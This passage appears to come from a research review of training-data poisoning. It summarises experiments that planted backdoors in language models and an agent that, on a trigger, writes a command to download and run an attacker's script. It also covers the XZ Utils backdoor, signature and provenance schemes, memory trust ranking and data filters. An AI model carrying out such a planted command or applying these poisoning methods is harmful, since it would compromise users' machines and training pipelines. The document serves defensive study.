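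Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model could not learn from the poisoned examples alone whether German went with the task or the name, because those examples always combined the same task with the same name. The clean examples showed the task without the name. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Because of this effect, a developer who tests a suspicious file by training a model on that file alone may find nothing wrong with it.

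Souly and colleagues found that the count also mattered most in fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

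where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example reduces the exponent by a tenth, which quickly pushes the success rate toward 100%. The size of the training set has far less influence. By this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The fit is rough, and it predicts lower totals than the actual runs required, but it shows how weak a defense extra clean data would be.

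The number required varies between attacks. When Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent in *SilentCall*, they also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the training data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

### Teaching an agent to run an attacker's command

A user who gets gibberish will at least notice that something is wrong. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behavior in an agent that turns requests into shell commands, which another program then runs on the user's computer. The attacker wants the trigger to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from his server and runs it. The command never changes, but he can change what the script does at any time, even long after training.

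The imagined attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data. He doesn't know the model's design or the format the developer will later use to mark who is speaking in a conversation. He also has no access to post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. The first, which they call demonstration, imitates the behavior the attacker wants. Each document is an invented conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The researchers wrote these conversations in 32 publicly known formats but left out the one their own agent would use, since a real attacker would have to guess it.

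The second design, declaration, uses ordinary technical prose, such as changelogs and forum answers, instead of conversations. Each document states as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The documents are meant to teach the model a falsehood that it can later apply in any format.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. One is a string of punctuation marks that hardly ever occurs in normal text. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must put that string somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other trigger is any file path that contains a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so an employee could activate the backdoor by making a routine request, without the attacker doing anything further.

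The researchers had another language model write the poisoned documents on 10,000 topics and in dozens of styles, always with the same trigger and command. If the documents had all looked alike, the model trained on them might have learned to issue the command only in one narrow setting.

They then trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Post-training had three stages, all using only clean data. The researchers first trained the models on about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general questions and safe answers, then on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse responses to sensitive requests, and finally on 200 shell tasks with answers that a program could check. They repeated the whole process three times for each kind of poisoned model.

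### What the finished agents did

Hu and colleagues tested the agents on about 1,000 new requests per trigger and let them try each request 32 times. They argue that the most relevant measure is how often at least one of the 32 attempts contains the attacker's command, because a popular agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table gives this figure and the success rate of a single attempt for the declaration design, averaged over the three repetitions, after all the post-training:

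| Parameters | Path trigger, any of 32 attempts | Path trigger, single attempt | Rare-string trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The attack became more effective as the models got larger, although individual runs varied widely. With the path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for between 24.4% and 83.5% of requests. Demonstrations were much less effective than declarations. Even at 4 billion parameters, agents trained on demonstrations produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 3.2% of requests with the path trigger and for almost none with the rare string.

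The two measures also show that the rare string worked repeatedly on a small group of requests and hardly ever on the rest. If every request had carried the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded for 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32, or about 44%, of the requests, but the actual figure was 10.5%. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different requests than from users repeating the same one.

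The researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of requests, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% cannot be attributed to the triggers alone. The path trigger appeared in requests to set up or configure something, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as searching logs, from which the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything.

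A success in these tests meant only that the agent wrote the command. Another language model judged that over 90% of a sample of the commands would have worked if pasted into a shell. Whether they did any harm would depend on the agent's permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model on an isolated network cannot contact an outside server, whatever its weights contain.

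### The tests without a trigger

The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger. After post-training, none of them issued it in response to 300 ordinary shell requests. When the researchers repeated the rare-string tests with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained on the same data without poison never issued it, even when the trigger was present. The poison therefore caused the behavior, and in the rare-string tests the trigger activated it.

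The controls for the path trigger are less complete, because Hu and colleagues do not report results for the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path. Some of the 92.7% may therefore be due to the kind of request rather than the company's name.

A developer who measured only general ability would not have noticed anything wrong. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned ones. The finished agents, poisoned or not, were about equally good at writing shell commands.

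### What later training removed

Post-training made the agents' backdoor more visible. With the path trigger and the declaration design, the largest models issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 30.2% of requests after pretraining. That share rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, then changed little after the second (91.3%) and third (92.7%). Hu and colleagues explain the early rise by the fact that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in their tests. Once the developer trained it to answer requests, it could also act on what it had learned from the poison.

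In some other experiments, later training nearly eliminated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched to German and fine-tuned it to answer German questions in English, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. This training opposed the behavior the attacker had planted, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean examples taught their agents to use the shell without correcting the false rule. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have trouble choosing examples that oppose it.

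*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* similarly reports that when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, denial of service, belief manipulation and the extraction of hidden instructions all survived post-training, but jailbreaking did not. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works against a jailbreak even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. It doesn't directly counter gibberish output or a false belief about a product.

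Clean training can also weaken a backdoor without targeting it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with enough harmless examples, the attack success rate fell nearly to zero. Continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the German-switching backdoor, but slowly. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents would survive realistic post-training. In the earlier experiments, the denial-of-service attack could survive post-training with as little as 0.001% poison, but that is a larger share than the 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter models.

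### 420,000 tokens against 100 million

The 250 documents that made models produce gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens. The main agent experiment used 100 million tokens of poison (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many. Its poisoned documents were much shorter, at around 200 tokens each, so there were roughly half a million.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. Using the declaration design and the rare string, they trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each of three poison rates:

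| Share of tokens | Approximate tokens of poison | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest poisoning rate that still worked was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. With 32 attempts at each of the 1,000 requests containing the trigger, the agent issued the command for about 14 of them. It never did so for the same requests without the trigger. This is evidence that a trace of the backdoor survived, but it comes from a single training run. The backdoor worked slightly less well in the 0.01% model, which had twenty times as much poison, a difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

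This was slightly more poison than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish, yet fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command in five runs that covered all three model sizes. That result does not directly test the gibberish study's number, because 250 of these shorter documents contain only about 50,000 tokens.

The agent's backdoor probably needs more poison. Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce a working command with the right address. It also has to apply a rule learned from technical documents in a kind of conversation it never saw alongside that rule, and retain the rule through three stages of post-training. Anthropic cautions that the 250-document result may not extend to more complex behaviors, such as writing unsafe code or bypassing safety measures, which earlier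 researchers found harder to plant.

The factor of 240 doesn't measure how much harder the agent's backdoor is, because the experiments also differed in their models, training data, document lengths and definitions of success, and because Hu and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would work well. For the path trigger at 4 billion parameters, they tested no amount between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so a strong version of that attack might need far less than 100 million tokens.

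It is also unclear whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. With the rare string, Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents into training sets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, each used for a different size of model. The success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which show no clear trend, and each comes from one run. In a modern dataset such as Dolma 3, which has roughly 8 trillion tokens of web pages, an attack that required 0.1% of the data would need 8 billion tokens, whereas one that depended on the number of documents might still need only 100 million.

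### Hashing the poisoned corpus

Hashing the finished corpus before training would not have affected the backdoor in either experiment, because the poison was already in the files and every hash would have matched.

A hash of the published FineWeb dataset would have exposed the insertion in the agent experiment, but only because the researchers added their documents after FineWeb was published. The insertion stands in for an attacker who puts pages on the web before the crawl, and in that case the hash of the published dataset would cover the poison too.

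### From a website to the corpus

The main limitation of both experiments is that the researchers inserted the poison directly into the corpus, so they did not test whether a crawler would find the documents, an extractor would keep the text, or the curator's filters would let it through. HalfLife's estimates for comments show that some text can survive these steps, but they do not give a survival rate for these documents.

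Filters would probably catch the gibberish documents, since much of their text is random. Declarations look like ordinary documentation, and Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have little basis for removing them, though they did not run any filters on the documents. But all of the poisoned documents contain the same command with the same address, so a curator who counted repeated commands might notice that half a million pages point to one obscure server.

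Anthropic considers access to the training data a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need. It argues that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length, so they did not test whether one very long page would work as well as 250 separate ones.

A page that a crawler saves may never reach a training dataset, as the near-absence of Nepenthes pages from FineWeb suggests. The generator of those pages wasn't designed to pass the filters, so a careful attacker might get more pages through. The attacker would still have to publish more than 250 documents to get 250 into the training data.

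## Signatures and provenance records on malicious material

In February and March 2024, a programmer using the name Jia Tan published two releases of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way into a computer. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that a wide range of Linux software depends on. Jia Tan was one of the project's maintainers and had the right to publish releases, and both releases carried Jia Tan's valid signature.

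### How the XZ backdoor passed the checks

Jia Tan had earned that position over a long period. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes emails that pressed the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, to give Jia Tan more control. The emails came from addresses that appear almost nowhere else on the internet and were probably fake. By September 2022 Jia Tan was announcing plans for the next release, and in November Collin arranged for bug reports to go to both of them.

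Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, where anyone can read the project's source code, but it was compressed and disguised as test files. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the release tarballs, the archives that Linux distributions download to build their own packages. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out that someone who looked through the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

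Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced what happened when a distribution built the package. A hidden script checked that it was running on 64-bit Linux, with a particular compiler, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. If so, it added the malicious code to liblzma, the project's compression library. On Debian and several other distributions, the server that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. The added code then replaced a function that the server uses to check login keys. Freund had not yet worked out what an attacker would have to send, but thought the code probably gave access without a valid login or let the attacker run commands.

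The usual checks would have passed. A hash of the tarball would have matched, because the malicious instructions were already there when Jia Tan made it. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had stored Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, and Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that the same key had apparently signed both the old releases and the new ones. Checking the signature would have correctly confirmed that the holder of Jia Tan's key had approved exactly these bytes.

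Comparing the tarball with the repository would have exposed the extra instructions. This comparison is also an integrity check, but it detects changes from an earlier point in time. It would not have exposed the disguised test files, which were the same in both places. If Jia Tan had put the instructions in the repository too, the comparison would have shown no difference, though other programmers would have had a better chance of reading them.

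Freund found the backdoor because it slowed logins on his Debian test systems. Logins were using too much computing power, and a failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. A tool for finding memory errors was also reporting problems. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to the XZ project and published his findings on 29 March. The Intercept (2024) described the discovery as inadvertent. When he published, few distributions had adopted the new releases, and most of those had put them only in pre-release versions.

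A poisoned dataset is less likely to be discovered this way. Freund could measure what XZ Utils did because it was running on his computer. Training data does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, and even then, the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained performed normally on standard tests.

### What the 2025 guidance asks people to certify

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on protecting the data used in AI systems, in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the guide to defense companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Data Security* recommends using hashes to detect changes in storage or transit. It also recommends signing the original data and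 having whoever revises the data sign each revision. A signed ledger, which people can add to but whose old entries they can't alter, should record where the data came from and what happened to it.

Signatures and provenance records show who approved a version and whether it has changed. The guidance relies on people to keep malicious material out. Before taking in a dataset, a curator or trainer should verify "as much as possible" that it is free of malicious or inaccurate material, and then sign it. The check comes first because signing preserves whatever is in the dataset, including anything the check missed.

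For web data, NSA and its partners largely repeat the advice of Carlini and colleagues, with the same caveats. They recommend hashes for image indexes, and random order or a delay for Wikipedia snapshots. They also want curators to check regularly whether the listed images have changed. They write that an attacker could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, but that figure is a cautious estimate of the attacker's success, not a maximum. They advise organizations that cannot examine web crawls properly not to use them until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

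The guidance also recommends two kinds of certificate. Under the first, trainers should consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. An honest provider can sign this after checking the data against reports of earlier attacks, and the statement would be true even if the data contained undiscovered poison. Under the second, curators of web-scale datasets should certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. This is much closer to a guarantee that the data is benign, but no curator can establish that for billions of pages, so in practice the certificate would show that the curator had looked for such material and found none.

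A dishonest curator could sign either certificate. The guidance makes a better suggestion, that model developers and curators describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. An outsider could repeat the tests but could not check a bare promise that the data is clean. NSA and its partners call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now.

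Some of the guidance's wording still makes integrity checks sound more powerful than they are. Its main definition of data integrity comes from the US intelligence community, which defines it as the degree to which people can trust data because of its origin and history. Only a second sentence, about data in transit, gives the narrow meaning. The guidance also lists integrity checks among the ways to detect poisoned samples, without adding that they detect only samples changed after hashing.

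### Signed dataset declarations in TAIBOM

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar, signed list for AI systems. For each training dataset, it records a hash, a source address, the time of access and the license. Further signed entries link the dataset to the training code, the settings and the resulting weights.

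Safronov and colleagues include poisoning among the problems that TAIBOM addresses. Their method compares the dataset with its signed hash and rejects it if they differ. This detects poison inserted after the provider signs. If the provider inserts the poison before signing, the declaration can still be accurate in every field, with the right hash, address and license.

The TAIBOM paper warns in its discussion of limitations that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". TAIBOM's guarantees assume that dataset providers and the authorities that issue signing keys are trustworthy. A provider who publishes poisoned data violates the first assumption. The paper compares TAIBOM's features with those of other formats but does not test TAIBOM against an attack.

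Because hashing petabytes of data takes a long time, they suggest that a signer might cover only a sample of the data's blocks, but this could weaken even the protection against later changes. Suppose the signature covers a secret, random 1% of the blocks, and an attacker later alters 250 documents. The chance that the sample misses all of them is about 8% (0.99^250) if each is in a different block, and 99% if they are all in the same block. An attacker who can find out which blocks the signature covers can avoid them.

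### Forty-eight truck labels

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) makes a stronger claim for signing. The paper describes an attack on a model that identifies passing vehicles by sound, and a signed pipeline intended to prevent such an attack. The data is about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne, of which about 84% are of cars and fewer than 3% are of trucks.

The attack relabels 48 trucks as cars without changing the recordings themselves. These were 0.5% of all the recordings, but about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Over three training runs, the models classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme points out that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack on a rare class. If a class makes up a share β of the data, misclassifying every example of it can reduce accuracy by at most β.

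The general point is sound, but the 95.7% figure is less certain than it looks. A model that always answered "car" would misclassify every truck and still be right about 84% of the time, only about three points below the unpoisoned model. Dahme reports that the unpoisoned model called almost no trucks cars, but does not say how many trucks it identified correctly. If it had recognized most of them, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy did not change. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks. At the highest poisoning rate, Dahme reports 192 flipped labels, more than the number of trucks available for training.

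In the proposed defense, each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. Once the sound features are ready, a program computes a hash for every recording:

ℓ_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i^wav ‖ h_i^feat),

where id_i identifies the recording, y_i is its label, the last two terms are hashes of the audio and of the features computed from it, and ‖ means joining the values together. The program combines these hashes into a single root, as in a transparency log. Changing one label changes the root, so the trainer's software detects the mismatch and stops.

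Whether this prevents the attack depends on who flips the labels and when. Suppose an outside firm listens to the recordings, writes the labels and signs the file:

| Who changes "truck" to "car" | Label under the firm's signature | What the trainer's check finds |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder, after the firm signs | Truck | A mismatch, and training stops |
| An intruder, before the firm signs | Car | A match |
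| The firm itself | Car | A match |
| An employee with a key for a later stage, who signs a new file | Truck | A match, unless someone compares the new labels with the firm's |

Dahme's threat model includes a compromised labeling firm and a malicious insider. Dahme says the pipeline eliminates the trust assumptions that these attacks exploit, but it does so only against an intruder who tampers with the data after it is signed. The labeling firm can still sign false labels with its own key. Dahme also chose a type of signature that should withstand future quantum computers, which makes forgery harder but doesn't stop the firm, because it has no need to forge a signature.

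The trainer would have to check the firm's labels against the recordings to find the false ones. A second firm could label a sample independently, much as Clark and Wilson had one clerk order the crates and another confirm their arrival. Dahme also recommends measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle, which would reveal that the model misses trucks. That test needs correct labels too, so the trainer should not get them from the same firm.

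### Valid credentials on AI-generated images

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching a manifest, which is a block of signed statements about origin and editing, to pictures and other media. Some AI companies also put an invisible watermark in the pixels of pictures their models generate. A program can check for either one without checking for the other.

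Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, made provenance manifests and watermarks disagree. They generated 500 pictures with an AI model, added a 256-bit watermark, and attached two manifests to copies of the same pictures. The accurate manifest named the image generator and marked the picture as AI-generated. The misleading one recorded an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for AI origin.

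All 500 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic check, and the watermark detector still identified all 500 pictures as AI-generated. It recovered at least 97.3% of the watermark's bits from each picture, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance and found in pictures without a watermark. A public verification site displayed one of the pictures as AI-generated when the researchers submitted it with the honest manifest, and as human-edited when they submitted it with the misleading one.

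Nemecek and colleagues signed both manifests with their own key, so they did not need to forge a signature or steal a key. A valid signature does not prove that the signed statements are true or complete. The C2PA standard also allows a signer to say nothing about AI origin, which is why they describe the deception as the omission of a single field. Their misleading manifest also named a different action and a different program, so that description understates what they did. In a more ordinary case, someone could make a small edit to an AI-generated picture in a real photo editor, and every statement in the manifest would be true even if it omitted the picture's AI origin.

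The demonstration does not show that a deployed verifier would have accepted the pictures without a warning. The researchers had issued their own certificate, and the site displayed a warning that the issuer was not recognized. They expect a certificate from a recognized authority to remove the warning, which is likely, but they did not test one.

The researchers propose checking the manifest and the watermark together to detect when they contradict each other. Their program correctly classified all 3,500 test images, which were seven versions each of 500 pictures. Some versions had been compressed, cropped or degraded like screenshots before signing. The test did not include genuine photographs with valid manifests, or pictures whose watermark had been deliberately removed. If an attacker removed the watermark, nothing would contradict the valid manifest.

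A curator who wanted only human-made pictures could use the combined check to reject some of the fakes. He could not use it to identify benign pictures, because even a real photograph with an accurate manifest can poison the training data when paired with the wrong caption.

### What the records are good for after an attack

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance does not prove content true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. They still value provenance because it protects authors from impersonation and helps readers distinguish sources they trust from those they don't. A trainer who accepts only files signed by five organizations gets the same benefit, because an outsider has to deceive or infiltrate one of the five, or steal a key. The XZ attacker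 needed well over a year of apparently helpful work to become a trusted insider.

Signatures also helped people clean up afterwards. Within 40 minutes of Freund's message, Liguori (2024) replied on the same mailing list that he would trust nothing from the project's website, including older releases, because the attacker evidently had the signing key. In a statement that Openwall (2024) preserved the next day, Collin wrote that Jia Tan had created and signed the two bad releases, and that he himself had created every release that carried his own signature. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, the page where Collin kept updating this account, adds that Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, not to its main website. Users could therefore sort the old releases by signer instead of discarding them all, but they still had to believe that Collin was honest and that nobody else had his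 key.

The signature identified only a key, so it could not show who had used it. Persson saw two possible explanations: the attacker had been preparing for a long time, or someone had taken over an honest developer's key and accounts. Freund thought the second less likely because the developer had spent several weeks discussing supposed fixes for problems that the backdoor caused. A signature alone could not have supported that conclusion, which he drew from the project's public history of changes and messages, a form of provenance in the wider sense.

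Records of training data could support the same kind of investigation. Suppose a curator buys text from 300 suppliers, who each sign what they deliver, and a researcher discovers that one supplier's files contain a hidden trigger. The curator can list and remove everything else from that supplier, even if the other files look harmless. This doesn't require searching for similar wording, which would fail against a source like Poison Fountain. If the trainers kept the kind of links TAIBOM describes, they could also find every model trained on those files. NSA and its partners recommend their ledger partly because it helps identify where malicious data came from.

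The next step is revocation, in which an authority announces that people should no longer accept a key or a signed file. Young and colleagues want the operators of verification sites to update their lists of trusted signers after incidents. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that TAIBOM needs a way to withdraw approval from a poisoned dataset, but leave it to future work. Without revocation, the poisoned dataset would keep passing every check after it was exposed, which is a serious gap in a system meant to deal with poisoning.

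Whoever revokes a key also has to decide how far back the revocation applies. If a thief stole the key in June, files that the owner signed in May may be fine, but if the owner was the attacker, all of the signed files are suspect. Revocation does not change a model that has already learned from the files, so the developer has to retrain it without them or find another way to remove the behavior they caused.

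All these benefits begin after somebody has found the poison, and the records may do little to help anyone find it. An engineer found the XZ backdoor because he wondered why his logins were half a second slower.

### The cost of ranking down untrusted sources

A developer could use provenance before any attack is detected, by giving less weight to material from sources that she has no reason to trust. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the possible drawbacks of this approach in an AI agent's memory, a store of text that the agent searches when it answers a question. The study therefore concerns retrieval, not training.

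Karunanidhi tested Aegis, a memory system from his own company, on 120 questions about long chat histories. Three false statements per question, about 1.2% of the stored text, reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, regardless of whether the text is true. A user's own conversation counts as internal, while web pages and the output of other programs count as untrusted.

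When the agent searches its memory, Aegis ranks the results by a score whose main part is

w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

where similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question, trust is 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones, and the two weights determine how much each counts. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory outranks an internal one only if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, the necessary lead was 0.175. The false statements copied the wording of the questions and had a lead of about 0.32, so the defense made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the necessary lead to 0.544, and ran three tests:

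| What carried the untrusted label | Poison present? | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the stronger ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poison | Yes | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The poison and some irrelevant genuine text | Yes | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine text that contained the answers | No | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% figure is inflated because the ranking removed irrelevant text along with the poison, which made the answers easier to find. In the last test, the agent did not receive a memory containing the answer for any of the 120 questions. In about 96% of its answers, it said that it did not know rather than inventing something.

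Karunanidhi acknowledges that the last test is an extreme case, and estimates that an agent with a tenth of its evidence from untrusted channels would lose about a tenth of its answers. He also concludes that no weight in this kind of scoring formula would work, since any weight strong enough to stop the attacker would exclude all untrusted material. However, he tried only two settings, and his results complicate the claim. The stronger setting excluded all the genuine answers in one test, but in the first test the poison still made up 8.8% of the text that the agent received, probably because the author of the false statements had worded them to match the questions.

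He suggests capping the share of retrieved text that comes from untrusted channels, instead of lowering that text's score, but he has not built such a system. The cap would also depend on the labels being right. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can launder untrusted text, for instance by getting the agent to summarize it, so that the summary counts as the agent's own. Similar laundering is possible when a language model rewrites web pages for a training set, if the record names the model but omits the page.

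The percentages do not carry over to training. The agent received only the 15 highest-ranked memories for each question, so a page that ranked sixteenth had no effect, whereas a trainer can use a page less often without dropping it. A trainer who sets a minimum trust level does drop pages below it, however, and may lose facts that appear nowhere else. The HalfLife researchers' proposal to give less weight to pages with open comments could cause similar losses, especially on subjects that people discuss mainly on forums and small blogs.

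## Filters and training methods meant to remove or outvote poison

Developers can rank text by its source without examining its content. Other defenses target the poison itself. Filters are designed to find poisoned documents and remove them before training. Voting methods assume that some poison will remain, and are designed to keep a small amount of it from changing the model's answers.

### How many documents get past a filter

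A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless documents it removes. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that deletes everything has perfect recall.

If an attacker needs d poisoned documents in the training data and the filter's recall is r, he must publish about

N = d / (1 − r)

documents. Banerjee and Aarne use this relation in a footnote to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. They set d at 250, the number that made models produce gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. At 99% recall, one document in 100 gets through, so the attacker must publish about 25,000. At 99.9% he needs about 250,000. The footnote gives these results in tokens, as 29 million and 287 million, and compares them with the 100 trillion tokens that might go into a model with 5 trillion parameters.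 Even the larger amount is only 0.00029% of that.

By the same numbers, a filter multiplies the attacker's work by 100 or 1,000. That would stop someone who posts comments by hand, but it would hardly hinder a site owner who generates pages with a program, since Poison Fountain already generates a new document for every request.

The footnote assumes 1,150 tokens per document, which is too low. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680, which is consistent with their percentages, since 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens is 416,000, or about 1,660 for each of 250 documents. The lower figure may come from adding the two averages in their recipe, which joins 500 characters of ordinary text to 650 random tokens, but 500 characters of English make only about 125 tokens. The random tokens came from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer, and if the trained models used a different one, it may have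 split the gibberish into more tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, the attacker needs 42 million tokens at 99% recall and 420 million at 99.9%. The document counts and the argument don't change.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The assumption that 250 documents would suffice in a model with 5 trillion parameters matters more than the length of the documents. The largest model in the gibberish experiments had 13 billion parameters, about 1/385 as many. Other attacks may need far more poison. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents in their main experiment with agents. If an attack required that many to get past a filter with 99% recall, the attacker would have to submit 50 million.

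The formula also assumes that every document has the same, independent chance of getting through, but a filter usually gives similar results for similar documents. Under the formula's assumption, 25,000 documents would yield 250 survivors on average, and an attacker would have to publish about 28,000 to be 95% sure of 250. If an attacker can write poison in 100 styles and the filter misses exactly one of them, its recall across the styles is 99%. An attacker who can run the filter, as anyone can with the published filters behind Dolma 3, can find the style that passes and publish 250 documents in it instead of 25,000.

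Similarity among poisoned documents can also help the defender. If the 24,750 documents the filter caught share a trigger or a web address with the 250 it missed, a curator can identify that shared feature in the caught documents and search for it in the remaining data.

False positives make that search harder. Banerjee and Aarne set them at zero to keep the example simple, and warn that real filters remove a lot of harmless data. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, of which 25,000 are poisoned, and the filter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 24,750 poisoned documents and about 100 million harmless ones. Only about one removed document in 4,000 is poisoned, so a curator who reads a few hundred of them will probably see none. Losing a random 1% of the corpus would do little harm, since developers already discard most of what they crawl. The loss would be serious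 if the false positives were mainly documents of one kind, such as manuals with instructions to download and run a script.

### What recent filters caught

Filtering can work well at the scale of pretraining when developers know what they want to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers, kept 6,178 of them, and removed every document that contained at least two. This blocklist caught about 98% of the target documents in two tests, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were not targets. It removed roughly 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents (8.42%). In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some. The most thorough use of that classifier added less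 than 1% to the compute used for training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, the score fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. The average on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the subject again with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

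A filter with 98% recall was good enough here because the 2% it missed was too little for the models to learn the subject well. If a backdoor takes 250 documents, an attacker facing the same recall would need to publish only 12,500 for 250 to get through. The blocklist also depends on knowing the subject in advance, and a curator who doesn't know the trigger has no terms to search for. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge better than general tendencies such as toxicity. A backdoor resembles knowledge in that a model can learn it from a few documents, but an attacker chooses the words in those documents to evade the filter, which scientists writing papers don't try to do.

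Removing smaller pieces of text might help with poisoned comments, which often survive because most filters evaluate the page as a whole. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens suppresses unwanted abilities and harms the rest of the model less than removing whole documents does, and that the advantage of filtering grows with model size. A similar filter could remove a poisoned comment and keep the article above it, but it would have to recognize the comment as poison, and the classifier in that paper detects dangerous knowledge.

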